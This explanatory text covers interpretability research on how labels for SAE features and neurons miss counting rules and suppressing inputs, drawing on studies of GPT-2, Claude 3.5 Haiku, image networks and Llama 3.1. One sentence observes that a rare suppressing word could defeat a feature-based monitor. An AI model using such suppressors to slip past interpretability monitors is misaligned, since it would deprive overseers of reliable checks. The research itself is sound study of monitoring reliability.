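The method for turning scores into rules assumes that input features with high value scores also attract attention. This assumption can fail, for example when a feature fires whenever the previous token is an adjective. The head would then attend to that token because of its position, while the value score would depend on its being an adjective, so no single input feature would have both a high attention score and a high value score.

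### An invented head with a count and a suppressor

Suppose a head has an output feature that fires when $u^\top y_t$ is above 0.45, and only three tokens receive noticeable attention. In a real SAE, a negative encoder bias sets such a threshold. All the numbers here are invented.

| Token | Value | Attention weight before normalising |
|---|---|---|
| A, the word "whale" | +1 | 1 |
| the marker at the start of the text | 0 | 4 |
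| B, the name "Moby" | −1 | 9 |

The weights in the last column are the exponentials in the formula for $a_{t,i}$, and dividing each by their total gives the attention shares. A text with $n$ copies of "whale" and no "Moby" therefore gives an output of

$$\frac{n \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 0}{n + 4} = \frac{n}{n+4}$$

One "Moby" adds −9 to the top of this fraction and 9 to the bottom.

| Copies of "whale" | Copies of "Moby" | Output | Feature |
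|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | off |
| 3 | 0 | 0.43 | off |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | on |
| 6 | 0 | 0.60 | on |
| 6 | 1 | −0.16 | off |
| 27 | 1 | 0.45 | off |
| 28 | 1 | 0.46 | on |

The feature thus has a counting rule, which requires at least four copies of "whale", and an absence rule, which requires that "Moby" not appear. The absence rule isn't strict, because 28 copies of "whale" outweigh one "Moby", but few texts contain that many.

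An explainer given the ten strongest texts, each with perhaps ten or more copies of "whale", would probably write "the word 'whale'" or "passages about whales". The texts would not reveal a minimum count, since passages about whales naturally repeat the word and none of the ten shows what happens when it occurs only twice. The explanation would also omit "Moby", which appears in none of the ten. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and ten texts of 64 tokens can contain at most 640 of them. "Moby" is therefore one of more than 49,000 missing tokens, nearly all of which are missing for reasons unrelated to the feature.

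The label's accuracy depends on the texts. Suppose that 100 texts contain "whale": 60 fewer than four times, 10 at least four times along with "Moby", and 30 at least four times without "Moby". The label "the word 'whale'" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.3 on these texts. But a detection test that uses random texts as its negative items would probably give the label a perfect score, because random texts rarely contain the word.

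More exemplars would help the explainer find the count but not the suppressor. If it also received texts that barely activate the feature, it could detect that they all contain at least four copies of "whale". But "Moby" is missing from activating texts at every level, except the very repetitive ones. Finding the suppressor requires examining texts that fit the label but don't activate the feature, or computing the scores.

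The same arithmetic shows that a suppressor doesn't need a negative value. The head's output is a weighted average, so an added token lowers it whenever that token's value is below the current average. If "Moby" had a value of 0, six copies of "whale" would give 6/19, or 0.32, and the feature would still be off. Even at +0.2, the output would be 0.41. A token can switch a feature off just by drawing attention away from the tokens that activate it.

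### Skip-gram rules in GPT-2 small

Friedman and colleagues trained a separate SAE of 2,048 features on the output of every head, using 2 billion tokens of web text. For the input features, they used an existing SAE with 24,576 features. Any two of these can form a rule, which gives about 604 million pairs for each output feature. They narrowed these to 10,000 pairs by keeping the 100 key features with the highest value scores and, for each of those, the 100 query features with the highest attention scores.

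They ranked these pairs in two ways. The weight-based ranking multiplies the value score by the attention score and requires no text. The gradient-based ranking uses a small set of training examples to measure how much a slight change in the pair's attention score changes the output feature's activation.

In the first layer, each input corresponds to one token, so researchers can read the rules as pairs of words. One output feature fires on "then" in sentences such as "If you want to take the risk, then". Its top-ranked pair combines "If" as the key (value score 0.139) with "then" as the query (attention score 0.132). This skip-gram explains most of the behaviour in the exemplars, and someone who read only the exemplars would probably have found it too.

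Another first-layer feature fires in passages about cars, on tokens as different as "stopping" and the last part of "Autopilot". Its rules pair keys such as "vehicle" and "truck" with queries such as "sober", "cruise" and "seat". No single pair covers the feature, so its description is a list of pairs joined by "or". The list is long but easy to follow because the pairs don't interact.

To test the rules, the researchers drew 100 features at random from each head, which makes 14,400 in all. For each feature, they collected the 100 text prefixes with the highest activations and 100 random prefixes on which the feature was at zero. (The paper's appendix gives 150 of each.) They set some of these aside for evaluation. The rules predicted that a feature was active if the text contained any of its listed pairs, with positive value and attention scores. The researchers then computed precision,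 recall and the F1 score, which combines them:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

They conclude that around 100 skip-gram rules describe a majority of features well, though they set no threshold for "well". The fit improved as they added pairs. With few pairs, the gradient-based ranking had higher recall than the weight-based one but lower precision. Part of the difference in precision may come from the scoring convention, which gave a precision of 1 to any set of rules that never predicted an activation.

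Later layers had lower F1 scores and needed more pairs. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the input SAE may not provide the right units for describing attention at that depth. The inputs to later layers also already combine information from several tokens, so a rule stated in words would have to involve three or more words. The rules also leave out the computation done by the feed-forward layers between attention layers.

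This evaluation is easier than it may seem. The positive examples are the prefixes that activate the feature most strongly, so a rule could miss every weaker activation and still have perfect recall. The negative examples are random texts, which are unlikely to resemble the positives. The researchers point out that this favours recall over precision.

Using equal numbers of positives and negatives also raises precision. Suppose a set of rules matches 80% of the inputs on which a feature fires and 5% of those on which it doesn't. In a balanced test, its precision is 0.80/0.85, or 0.94. But if the feature fires on only 1% of ordinary tokens, the same rules have a precision of about 0.14 on ordinary text, because they match far more tokens on which the feature doesn't fire than tokens on which it does.

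The test also covers only skip-gram rules. These rules predict that a feature fires whenever one of its pairs is present, regardless of whether the text contains a suppressor or how often the pair occurs. For the invented whale feature, the pair of "whale" and the current token would have scored perfectly on this test. Good F1 scores therefore can't show that absence and counting rules are unimportant.

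A list of 100 pairs still has to be summarised into a label, and a label such as "words about driving in passages about cars" may be as loose as one based on exemplars. The list does have one advantage over exemplars, since anyone who doubts the label can check it against the pairs.

### How many features have an absence rule

To look for absence rules, Friedman and colleagues took the best skip-gram pair for each output feature, a key feature $k$ and a query feature $q$. They then searched for a distractor, meaning another key feature $k'$ for which

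$$A_{q,k'} > A_{q,k} \quad \text{and} \quad V_{k'} < 0$$

A token with such a feature draws more attention than the token that activates the output feature, and pushes the output feature down.

One first-layer feature has the skip-gram "://" followed by "com". It fires at the end of web addresses such as "http://video.cnbc.com", but not at the end of "http://twitter.com".

| Key | Value score | Attention score with "com" |
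|---|---|---|
| "://" | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| "twitter" | −0.007 | 0.097 |

A label such as "the end of a web address" would fit the exemplars but be wrong for Twitter's address, one of the most common in web text. The value score of "twitter" is nearly zero, so the token does little to lower the feature's activation directly. It must suppress the feature mostly by taking attention away from "://", as with a "Moby" of value 0. Friedman and colleagues compare this to feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides one concept among several features.

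The paper gives three different figures for how common absence rules are. According to the abstract, "over a fourth" of first-layer features have them. The introduction, also discussing the first layer, reports that "over a third" of skip-gram features are accompanied by at least one distractor. The results section reports them in "the majority" of skip-gram features and doesn't name a layer.

All three figures count features whose best pair has at least one distractor in the weights, but they cover different layers. The appendix shows the share rising in higher layers, so "the majority" most naturally refers to the share across all 12 layers. The two lower figures are compatible if the first-layer share is above a third, but the paper doesn't explain why it gives both. One possible reason is that it defines the best pair in two ways. In the main text, the best pair is the key with the highest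 value score and the query that attends most to that key. In the appendix, it is the pair with the highest product of scores. For some features, these would be different pairs with different distractors.

None of the three figures measures how often a feature is suppressed. A distractor counts even if its value score is barely below zero, as with "twitter", and even if it never occurs in the same text as the skip-gram. The search also covers thousands of candidates. Suppose five key features attract more attention from $q$ than $k$ does, and the signs of their value scores are random. The chance that at least one score is negative is $1 - 0.5^5$, or 97%. Whether a feature passes the test may therefore depend largely on how high $k$ ranks among the keys that $q$ attends to.

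The test can also miss suppressors. It examines only one pair per feature, although a feature may have a hundred useful pairs, and it requires a negative value, which would exclude tokens that suppress a feature only by drawing attention. The figures are best treated as a count of features that might have an absence rule, and each rule still has to be confirmed by testing the feature on text.

Friedman and colleagues found that, in ordinary web text, between 5% and 25% of the examples that contained a feature's skip-gram also contained its distractor. The feature's average activation was lower in those examples than in examples with the skip-gram alone.

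Another test of first-layer features used examples that contained the skip-gram and added the distractor's strongest token at the beginning, once or several times. The average activation fell with each copy, from a little under 0.5 with none to roughly 0.3 with three. Distractors weakened these features on average but didn't switch them off, though some individual features may have gone to zero while others hardly changed.

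Part of this fall may occur because any added token, distractor or not, takes some attention from the others. In the invented head, three extra tokens with a value of 0 and a weight of 1 would reduce the output for six copies of "whale" from 0.60 to 0.46. The comparison on ordinary text has the same problem, since longer passages are more likely to contain a distractor and also spread attention over more tokens. A control would add the same number of unrelated tokens and compare the two falls, but the paper does not report one. The weights still predict a larger fall for distractors, because the search selected distractors for their high attention scores.

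The scores and tests are good evidence that absence rules exist in GPT-2 small, and the Twitter feature is a clear example. They don't show how many labels are seriously wrong because of an absence rule. But even a rare suppressor could defeat a monitor if someone can choose to include the suppressing word.

### Repetitions of the word "games"

There is less evidence for counting rules. Friedman and colleagues isolated a few examples and didn't estimate how common such rules are. They present one in detail, a first-layer feature that fires on the word "games". In each of the excerpts that activate it most strongly, the word appears more than once.

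| Subject of the excerpt | Times "games" appears | Activation at the last "games" |
|---|---|---|
| girls who play video games | 4 | 0.79 |
| bugs in old computer games | 3 | 0.63 |
| games for smartwatches | 2 | 0.58 |
| close results in sport | 2 | 0.51 |

Activation rises with the number of repetitions. The smartwatch excerpt is only a few words long, so its two copies of "games" make up a larger share of the text than the two in the sports excerpt. An attention average would produce its higher activation, since the head responds to a word's share of attention and not directly to its count. But the excerpt with the highest activation also repeats "play" and "video", and either word might contribute. Adding or removing "games" in otherwise identical texts would separate these explanations.

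This example also shows that exemplars don't always hide counting rules. A reader can see the pattern in a list of exemplars if she has the activation values and thinks to count occurrences of the word. OpenAI's explainer receives an activation for every token, so it has the information it needs. A reader who sees only the passages would explain the feature as "the word 'games'" and would find no evidence in them against that explanation.

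The "games" excerpts also don't show a threshold. Activation is higher in excerpts that repeat the word more, but none contains "games" only once, so we can't tell whether the feature would be inactive or just weaker in that case.

Other researchers have proved that attention heads can count in principle. In some constructions, the head puts its leftover attention on the marker at the start of the text, as the invented head above does. Another construction checks whether brackets balance by giving opening and closing brackets opposite values, so the output depends on the difference between their counts. An explainer would need to notice that one kind of bracket outnumbers the other, which is harder than noticing a repeated word.

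### Features that follow the length of a line

A more direct way to find counting is to vary the count systematically and average over everything else. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text such as old emails and court rulings. The model has to estimate how many characters are already on the current line, but its input is a sequence of tokens without character counts.

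Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They then used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE whose features can span several layers, and computed each feature's average activation at every distance from the last line break. Of the 10 million features, ten had average activations that varied smoothly and strongly with that distance.

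Each of the ten features is active over its own range of distances. One seemed to fire between about 35 and 55 characters into the line, and another between about 45 and 65. The ranges overlap, so two features are usually active at any given distance, and they get wider further along the line. These counting rules have an upper limit as well as a lower one, because each feature switches off when the count gets too high.

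Exemplars didn't reveal this. Gurnee and colleagues report seeing dozens of features vaguely about line breaks, whose differences became clear only on the synthetic text. A label such as "text with line breaks" would have fitted all ten without distinguishing between them. If two of the ten are active at a typical distance, each is active at about a fifth of distances on average, so the label's precision on wrapped text would be roughly 0.2.

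Gurnee and colleagues found the same problem in another family of features, which respond to how much room was left when a line ended early. This information helps the model predict the next word, because if a line stopped 12 characters short of the limit, the next word is probably too long to have fitted. They remark that a researcher looking quickly at the exemplars might dismiss these as "newline" features.

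The mechanism resembles the invented head, with the last line break in place of the start-of-text marker. In a simplified version that Gurnee and colleagues describe, each token since the line break receives the same small share of attention, $\alpha$, and the line break receives whatever is left. The line break contributes 0 and every other token contributes its length in characters, $c_i$. After $j$ tokens the output is

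$$(1 - \alpha j) \cdot 0 + \sum_{i=1}^{j} \alpha\, c_i = \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{j} c_i$$

This is exactly proportional to the number of characters so far. It works only for lines of up to $1/\alpha$ tokens, because by then the attention on the line break has fallen to zero.

Real heads in the model are less tidy, and each contributes part of the count. One attends to the line break for about the first four tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens, while others switch at different points. Adding the outputs of five heads in the first layer gives an estimate of the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93 (1 is perfect). Using 11 heads from the first two layers raises the $R^2$ to 0.97.

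Interventions support the interpretation. Gurnee and colleagues removed the few directions that carry the character count, and the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also replaced the activations that represent one count with those for another, which changed whether the model predicted a line break. This evidence concerns the subspace that the ten features share, so it doesn't test each feature's label separately.

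Counting heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku also have distractors. Some heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but in listings of code changes they attend to the string "@@", which marks a new section. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the length of the line, the heads gave it part of their attention, and the model no longer predicted the line break correctly.

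They also ran the kind of control that Friedman and colleagues' insertion test lacks, trying 180 different two-character strings in the same places. Most strings moderately reduced the probability of a line break from its original 0.79, but a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. A few strings, mostly ones that occur in code, disrupted the prediction much more. The disruption tended to be larger for strings that drew more attention from the counting heads. Inserting almost any string therefore lowers the probability somewhat, and particular strings that draw more of the counting heads' attention lower it further. However, the test measured the model's prediction rather than any single feature's activation.

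Averaging shows only the effect of the variable the researcher chose. Three features in one dictionary are active in about the same part of the line, between roughly 20 and 45 characters. One fires at all line widths, another fires more on wide lines, and the third fires more near the end of the line. A researcher who averaged over all widths could label all three "20 to 45 characters into the line". She would also have to sort the texts by width to see that the label is incomplete for two of them.

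She would also first have to suspect that characters matter. Gurnee and colleagues got their first hint from an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influence which others on a particular prompt. It showed two features that seemed to depend on the position in the line, so the researchers searched for more. Their earlier attempts without a graph had made little progress, partly because they were looking for the wrong quantities. For a feature like the one for "games", the value and attention scores could show which token to count. Averaging over texts with one, two, three or more copies of that token would then show whether the feature has a threshold.

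## Inputs that switch a unit off

In GPT-2's attention layers, one token can suppress a feature by drawing attention away from another token. In other layers, a concept can suppress a neuron more directly, through a negative weight that lowers the neuron's activation whenever the concept appears. Labels based on the inputs that activate a unit most strongly can therefore omit suppressors anywhere in a network. Most of the evidence comes from image networks, where researchers can paste a suspected suppressor into a picture and measure the change in activation.

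### Three meanings of "negative"

"Negative" can describe three kinds of behaviour, each of which requires different evidence. Let $t$ be 1 if an input contains a unit's usual trigger and 0 otherwise, and define $c$ the same way for some other concept. The table gives the activations of three hypothetical units.

| Behaviour | Formula | Neither | Trigger only | $c$ only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
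| fires because $c$ is missing | $\max(0,\, 1 - c)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| fires on the trigger unless $c$ suppresses it | $\max(0,\, t - c)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has values below zero with their own meaning | $t - c$ | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

All three units reach their maximum on inputs that contain only the trigger, so an explainer given only those inputs would label them the same way. A unit that fires because $c$ is missing would also fire on nearly everything else, which an SAE's sparsity penalty discourages. SAE features of the kind described so far also can't go below zero, so signed values are mainly a problem for neurons. Suppression can affect both neurons and features, and it is the hardest of the three to detect. On its own, $c$ leaves the suppressed unit at 0, as an irrelevant input does, so the effect of $c$ is visible only when the trigger is also present.

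### Encoded absences in image networks

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, use the term "encoded absence" for any case in which adding a concept lowers a neuron's activation. Let $[x, C=1]$ be an input with the concept and $[x, C=0]$ the same input without it. Neuron $j$ encodes the absence of the concept in the context $x$ if

$$f_j([x, C=1]) < f_j([x, C=0])$$

A neuron encodes the absence of a concept if the concept's presence decreases the neuron's activation. This definition is broad. It covers both neurons that fire because a concept is missing and neurons that a concept suppresses, the decrease can be of any size, and a concept can be any family of inputs with a shared effect on the neuron. To encode an absence, a network needs only a negative weight on the concept and something that otherwise keeps the neuron active, such as a second concept or a constant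 bias.

Two standard ways of explaining image networks miss concepts that switch a unit off. Attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a unit's activation, but a missing concept has no pixels to highlight. Feature visualisation produces images that contain as little of the suppressing concept as possible.

Hesse and colleagues showed this result in a small trained network. They generated 20,000 images with 8 to 12 pixels in shades of red and blue, and added one green pixel to half of them. The network learned to tell the two halves apart, and one of its outputs was positive only when there was no green pixel. Both standard methods highlighted the red and blue pixels for this output. The label "red or blue pixels" would have a recall of 1 on these images but a precision of about 0.5, because every image has such pixels.

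Their remedy is to run the same methods on different inputs. For attribution, they explain the output for one class using images from other classes, where the missing concept appears and receives a negative score. For feature visualisation, they look for the input with the lowest activation, measured before the ReLU. In the small network, both changes revealed the green pixel.

They then tested three networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each channel (a neuron repeated across positions in the image) in the last layer before the classifier, they took the 100 images that activated it most, pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each, and measured the average activation again. The table gives the results for two of the networks.

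| Patch added to the top 100 images | VGG19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2.98 | 0.18 |
| random | 2.68 | 0.16 |
| among the most activating for the channel | 3.88 | 0.25 |
| among the least activating for the channel | 0.94 | 0.03 |

The random patches are an important control because any patch covers part of the picture and creates unnatural edges. Random patches lowered the activation slightly, while the least activating patches removed most of it. The effect was also strong in the first block of ResNet-50 but much weaker in the two middle blocks.

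The same test distinguishes concepts that suppress a neuron from concepts that are merely absent where it is active. An earlier method by Mu and Andreas produces labels such as "water and not blue", where "not" means that the neuron's active regions don't overlap with blue ones in the test images. That can happen even if blue has no effect on the neuron. When Hesse and colleagues pasted in patches of the concepts that this method had marked with "not", the activation in VGG19 was 2.51, compared with 2.53 for random patches in the same channels.

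Hesse and colleagues report a statistically significant effect in all 512 channels of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 neurons in a vision transformer. These counts are weak evidence of how many labels are wrong, because the researchers chose each channel's patches for their low activation and a very small difference can be significant. Another weakness is that the measurement for VGG19 and ResNet-50 averages over all positions in the image. This average falls below zero with larger patches, so it must include values from before the ReLU. A patch that produces strongly negative values in its own corner would therefore lower the average even if the channel's response to the rest of the image stayed the same.

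Hesse and colleagues tested whether suppressing a channel changes a network's predictions. For each image that ResNet-50 classified correctly, they found the channel that mattered most to the prediction and pasted in the eight patches that activated it least. The predicted class changed in 84% of cases, against 8% with random patches. But a patch showing another animal can also add evidence for that animal. When the researchers prevented any neuron's activation from rising, the predicted class changed in only 8.2% of cases, against 3.5% with random patches. Suppression alone therefore changes some predictions, though far fewer than the first comparison suggests. The test used the patches of only one channel per image, so the total effect of suppression may be larger.

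Inputs that switch a unit off can still matter a great deal in a particular application. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant one did. A standard correction penalises the network for using the patch as evidence for "benign". With this correction, the network recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 17% of those with one. It had also learned to treat a missing patch as evidence of malignancy, which the correction didn't address. Penalising both uses raised the 17% to only 43%.

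### Why the most inhibiting image may say little

*Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (Hamblin, Saha and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons to distrust the images found by minimising a unit's activation, an obvious way to look for suppressors. First, a ReLU outputs zero whether the activation is −8 or −0.1, so the difference doesn't affect later layers, and nothing in training pushes the unit to be strongly negative on any particular input. Second, the most inhibiting images often make no sense to people. In the first layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier, they look like the most exciting images with the colours reversed, but in later layers the two sets seem arbitrarily paired. In the paper's experiment, people learned to predict one set from the other in the first layer but not in later ones.

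They propose looking instead for images that excite and inhibit a unit at the same time, which they call maximally tense. To find them, they split the unit's activation into contributions from an earlier layer. If $h_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in that layer, its contribution to the unit $f$ is roughly

$$S_i = h_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i}$$

The total excitation $E^+$ is the sum of the positive contributions, and the total inhibition $E^-$ is the absolute value of the sum of the negative ones. Before the ReLU, $f$ is close to $E^+ - E^-$. Hamblin and colleagues tested several networks and found that this approximation held well for contributions from most layers, but not for contributions traced back to the pixels.

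Invented numbers show what the split adds.

| Image | $E^+$ | $E^-$ | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU | After the ReLU, with no inhibition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| most inhibiting | 0 | 8 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| tense | 5 | 6 | −1 | 0 | 5 |

The unit outputs 0 for all three images, but inhibition changes the output only for the tense one. Without inhibition, the unit would wrongly fire on that image.

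One of Hamblin and colleagues' examples is a unit in InceptionV1 that detects curves in a particular orientation. The images that inhibit it most show curves in the opposite orientation. Some of its tense images, which excite and inhibit it at once, contain an exciting curve in one place and an inhibiting curve in another, so the inhibiting curve is easy to identify. In others, the excitation and inhibition come from the same spot, and a heat map can't separate them. For those, the researchers synthesise two images from each tense image, one exaggerating the exciting content and the other the inhibiting content.

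Tense images can also mislead. Because unrelated concepts share neurons, an irrelevant concept may excite a unit by accident, and negative weights then cancel that excitation. Hamblin and colleagues reproduced this in small networks trained to compute the absolute values of six unrelated numbers. With 12 hidden neurons, each input affected only its own output, but as the number of neurons decreased, inputs increasingly excited and inhibited unrelated outputs.

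They found signs of the same problem in InceptionV1. Units almost always differed in their strongest images, but in the deeper layers many units shared their most tense images. Such an image may contain a lot of overlapping content rather than something that suppresses one unit in particular. An explainer given such an image could invent an exception to the unit's label that plays no role in the network.

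The two studies seem to disagree about late layers. Hamblin and colleagues see arbitrary pairings there, while Hesse and colleagues show three late channels in ResNet-50 that respond to one class and are suppressed by something similar. One pair is a Border Collie and a Leonberger, another dog breed. However, Hesse and colleagues illustrate each channel with three patches picked by hand from the eight least activating ones, and for two of these channels they show that the full set of eight contains several concepts. Three examples chosen this way don't show how often late suppressors are meaningful. The insertion test is better evidence that low-activation patches affect a channel, because it combines them with images that already activate it.

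### Neurons with two labels

In many language models, a neuron's negative values do reach later layers. In Llama 3.1, each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers that the layer computes from its input:

$$h = \mathrm{SiLU}(g) \cdot u$$

SiLU is a smooth version of the ReLU and never falls below about −0.28, but $u$ can be any number. If $g$ is large and $u$ is strongly negative, $h$ is strongly negative too. The layer then adds $h$ times a fixed direction to its output, so a value of −3 pushes the model in the opposite direction from +3. Sorting texts by their highest activation would find only one of these two behaviours.

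In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use separate descriptions for each neuron's positive and negative values. They trace which neurons contribute to a given answer in Llama 3.1 8B and interpret them with the descriptions, which Choi and colleagues generated automatically in 2024, choosing each from 20 candidates by simulation.

The negative side is often the relevant one. For the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues list 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions, 13 of them for their negative side. One neuron in layer 23 has the negative description 'the phrase "is" when referring to state capitals'. They could make the model name the state instead of its capital in most of their 50 questions by rescaling this neuron alone. But they chose the 23 by hand from 257 neurons because the descriptions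 fitted the task, so the list isn't evidence of how reliable descriptions usually are.

A less selective list comes from a task where the model must choose between singular and plural verbs. The table shortens some of the descriptions and adds one neuron from an addition task.

| Neuron | Positive description | Negative description | What Arora and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|---|
| layer 23, no. 5918 | "each", "one", "every one" | phrases containing "none of" | no separate analysis |
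| layer 30, no. 11158 | "it" and "may" | a Cyrillic token | positive on English "it", negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns |
| layer 19, no. 12056 | the token "podem" | direct references to objects or concepts | positive on Spanish and Portuguese plural forms of "can", negative on English plural subjects |
| layer 17, no. 4140 | words for qualities or categories | a plural suffix "-ink" | positive on plural nouns in several languages |
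| layer 28, no. 10436 | days of the week | years ending in 7 | negative side contributes when a sum ends in 7 |

The inputs that make a neuron's value positive and those that make it negative are sometimes near-opposites, such as "every one" and "none of", but one usually doesn't predict the other. For example, English "it" and Russian nouns, the two sides of one neuron, have no obvious relation. Describing each side separately is therefore more informative than describing one and assuming the other is its opposite.

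Many of the descriptions look unreliable. The description "Direct references to objects or concepts" omits that the subjects are plural, the property that matters for choosing the verb. "Words for qualities or categories" has the same fault. In both cases, Arora and colleagues found the pattern by reading the exemplars themselves.

The addition task gives a more objective check. Arora and colleagues asked the model for the sum of every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and measured how well each neuron's contribution separated sums with a given last digit from the rest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The negative side of a neuron in layer 21 scored 0.999 for sums ending in 1, although its description concerns the word "and" before lists. Arora and colleagues state that the descriptions generally omit this arithmetic role, though a few partly reflect it, such as "years ending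 in 7" for a neuron that scored 0.990 for sums ending in 7. These high scores are unlikely to be an accident of searching many neurons, because the same search for remainders after division by 3, 7 or 9 found only values close to chance.

A description can be fair for ordinary text and still omit what the neuron does in arithmetic, because sums may be rare among its exemplars. Splitting a neuron by sign only avoids mixing two behaviours in one list. Each half is still labelled from its strong exemplars, so the label can omit inputs that suppress it.

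### What an explainer would have to see

To find what suppresses a unit, an explainer needs inputs that contain the unit's usual trigger but do not activate it. The most useful ones are made by inserting a single phrase into a text that does activate the unit, because the phrase is then the only difference between the two texts and the likely suppressor. A third version, with an unrelated phrase of the same length, would serve as a control.

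Explaining a neuron that takes both positive and negative values also requires a separate list of its most negative exemplars. Almost any input can activate a unit that fires when a concept is missing, so the useful comparison is between ordinary inputs with and without that concept.

The usual ranking by activation can't find near misses, because after a ReLU they tie at zero with millions of irrelevant texts. Ranking by the value before the ReLU brings up the most inhibiting inputs, which often lack the trigger. A better search would rank the inputs that leave the unit at zero by excitation alone, $E^+$ in Hamblin and colleagues' notation, then discard those that rank highly for many other units. It would be simpler to look for silent texts that fit the current label, as methods that revise explanations with counterexamples do. None of these three studies gave near misses to an explainer,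 so they don't show how often it would identify the suppressor correctly.

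## Testing an explanation on new inputs

An explanation implies predictions about texts that were not used to produce it. Researchers can write new texts that fit the explanation and check whether the unit fires, or collect texts on which the unit fires and check whether the explanation covers them. In 2023, Huang and colleagues did both for OpenAI's explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL. GPT-2 XL and the model that wrote the explanations are now several generations old, but later tests use much the same design.

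### The highest-scoring neurons in GPT-2 XL

Huang and colleagues randomly selected 300 of OpenAI's explanations with simulation scores of at least 0.8, which are among the best by OpenAI's own measure.

They prepared separate sentences for each kind of error. A Type I error is a text that fits the explanation but doesn't activate the neuron, which lowers precision. To find these, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and write a sentence around each. A Type II error is a text that activates the neuron but doesn't fit the explanation, which lowers recall. To find these, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether each one fitted the explanation. They checked the sentences by hand, found that over 95% were valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones. Most mistakes involved spelling, because GPT-3.5 has no direct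 access to the letters inside a token, but a simple program could check those cases.

The explanations had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 score of 0.56. On average, the neurons did not activate on more than a third of the inputs that fit their explanations, and half of the inputs that activated them did not fit. The explanations still contained information about their neurons, since pairing them with random neurons gave an F1 score of zero.

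The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with the original simulation scores, so among these 300 explanations, a higher simulation score didn't indicate a better explanation. But all 300 had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, and correlations shrink when one variable covers such a narrow range. We therefore can't conclude that an explanation scoring 0.9 is no better than one scoring 0.1.

One neuron had the explanation "days of the week". It fired for weekdays after the word "on", but also for "Google" and "Facebook" after "on". Type I errors, where the explanation wrongly predicted that the neuron would fire, included weekdays without "on" before them. The explanation therefore left out both the need for a preceding "on" and some of the words that activate the neuron after it.

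To test another explanation, "small or minor changes, issues or improvements", Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as a "negligible" or a "drastic" impact on the economy. The neuron's activations were about as high for large changes as for small ones, so it probably responds to the size of a change in either direction. The researchers also read 100 explanations with Type II errors. In at least six, the neuron also fired on antonyms, such as "above" for a neuron explained as "below". In most other cases, the inputs the explanation missed were unrelated to it but formed a coherent concept of their own, as one would expect if a neuron combines several concepts.

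These percentages are not error rates on ordinary text, because each of the 20 phrases counts equally towards precision, no matter how rare it is, and recall depends on how many sentences of each kind the test contains. Huang and colleagues also intervened on neurons and found even less support for the explanations.

### Why ten texts can miss half of an explanation

How can an explanation with so many errors score above 0.8? Huang and colleagues give an example. Suppose that a neuron fires only on "2000" and that its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is false. The five strongly activating texts behind OpenAI's score all contain "2000", so the error can lower the score only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If a share $p$ of all texts contain it, the probability of that is

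$$1 - (1 - p)^5 \approx 5p$$

Suppose that "2001" occurs in 0.01% of texts. The probability that at least one of five random scoring texts contains it is then $1 - 0.9999^5$, or about 0.05%. The scoring texts would therefore expose the error in about one such explanation in 2,000, and the other 1,999 could get a perfect score. A researcher would need about 30,000 random texts for a 95% chance of including "2001". If she instead asked a language model for examples that fit the explanation, about half would contain "2001", and the precision of 0.5 would be obvious.

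The ten texts are just as unlikely to reveal an omission, such as a rare, unrelated word that also weakly activates the neuron. Writing texts based on the explanation can't reveal this error either, because the explanation doesn't mention the word. Finding it requires starting from the neuron's activations, as Huang and colleagues did for Type II errors.

The importance of the false half depends on how the explanation is used. If "2000" is nine times as common as "2001" in the monitored text, the explanation's precision on that text is 0.9 rather than 0.5.

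### Features that stay silent on texts like their exemplars

When an explanation fails to predict a neuron's activations, the explanation is wrong, because the neuron is part of the language model. With an SAE feature, the failure may also come from the SAE's separate training. That training may have produced a feature that fires on only some instances of a concept, with no simple rule for which ones, and no short explanation of such a feature would be accurate.

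To separate these causes, *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) tested features without using explanations. For each feature, the researchers collected 15 short excerpts that activated it, ten with the strongest activations and five from a wider range of activation strengths. Each excerpt contained the activating token and the ten tokens on either side. GPT-4.1-mini then wrote ten new texts similar to these excerpts, and the researchers measured the share that activated the feature.

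Tian and colleagues call this share the feature's sensitivity. It corresponds to the precision of an ideal explanation, one that fits only texts like the exemplars. In early trials, they also gave the writing model an automatically generated description of the feature. The new texts then activated the feature less often, which they attribute to the descriptions being too general.

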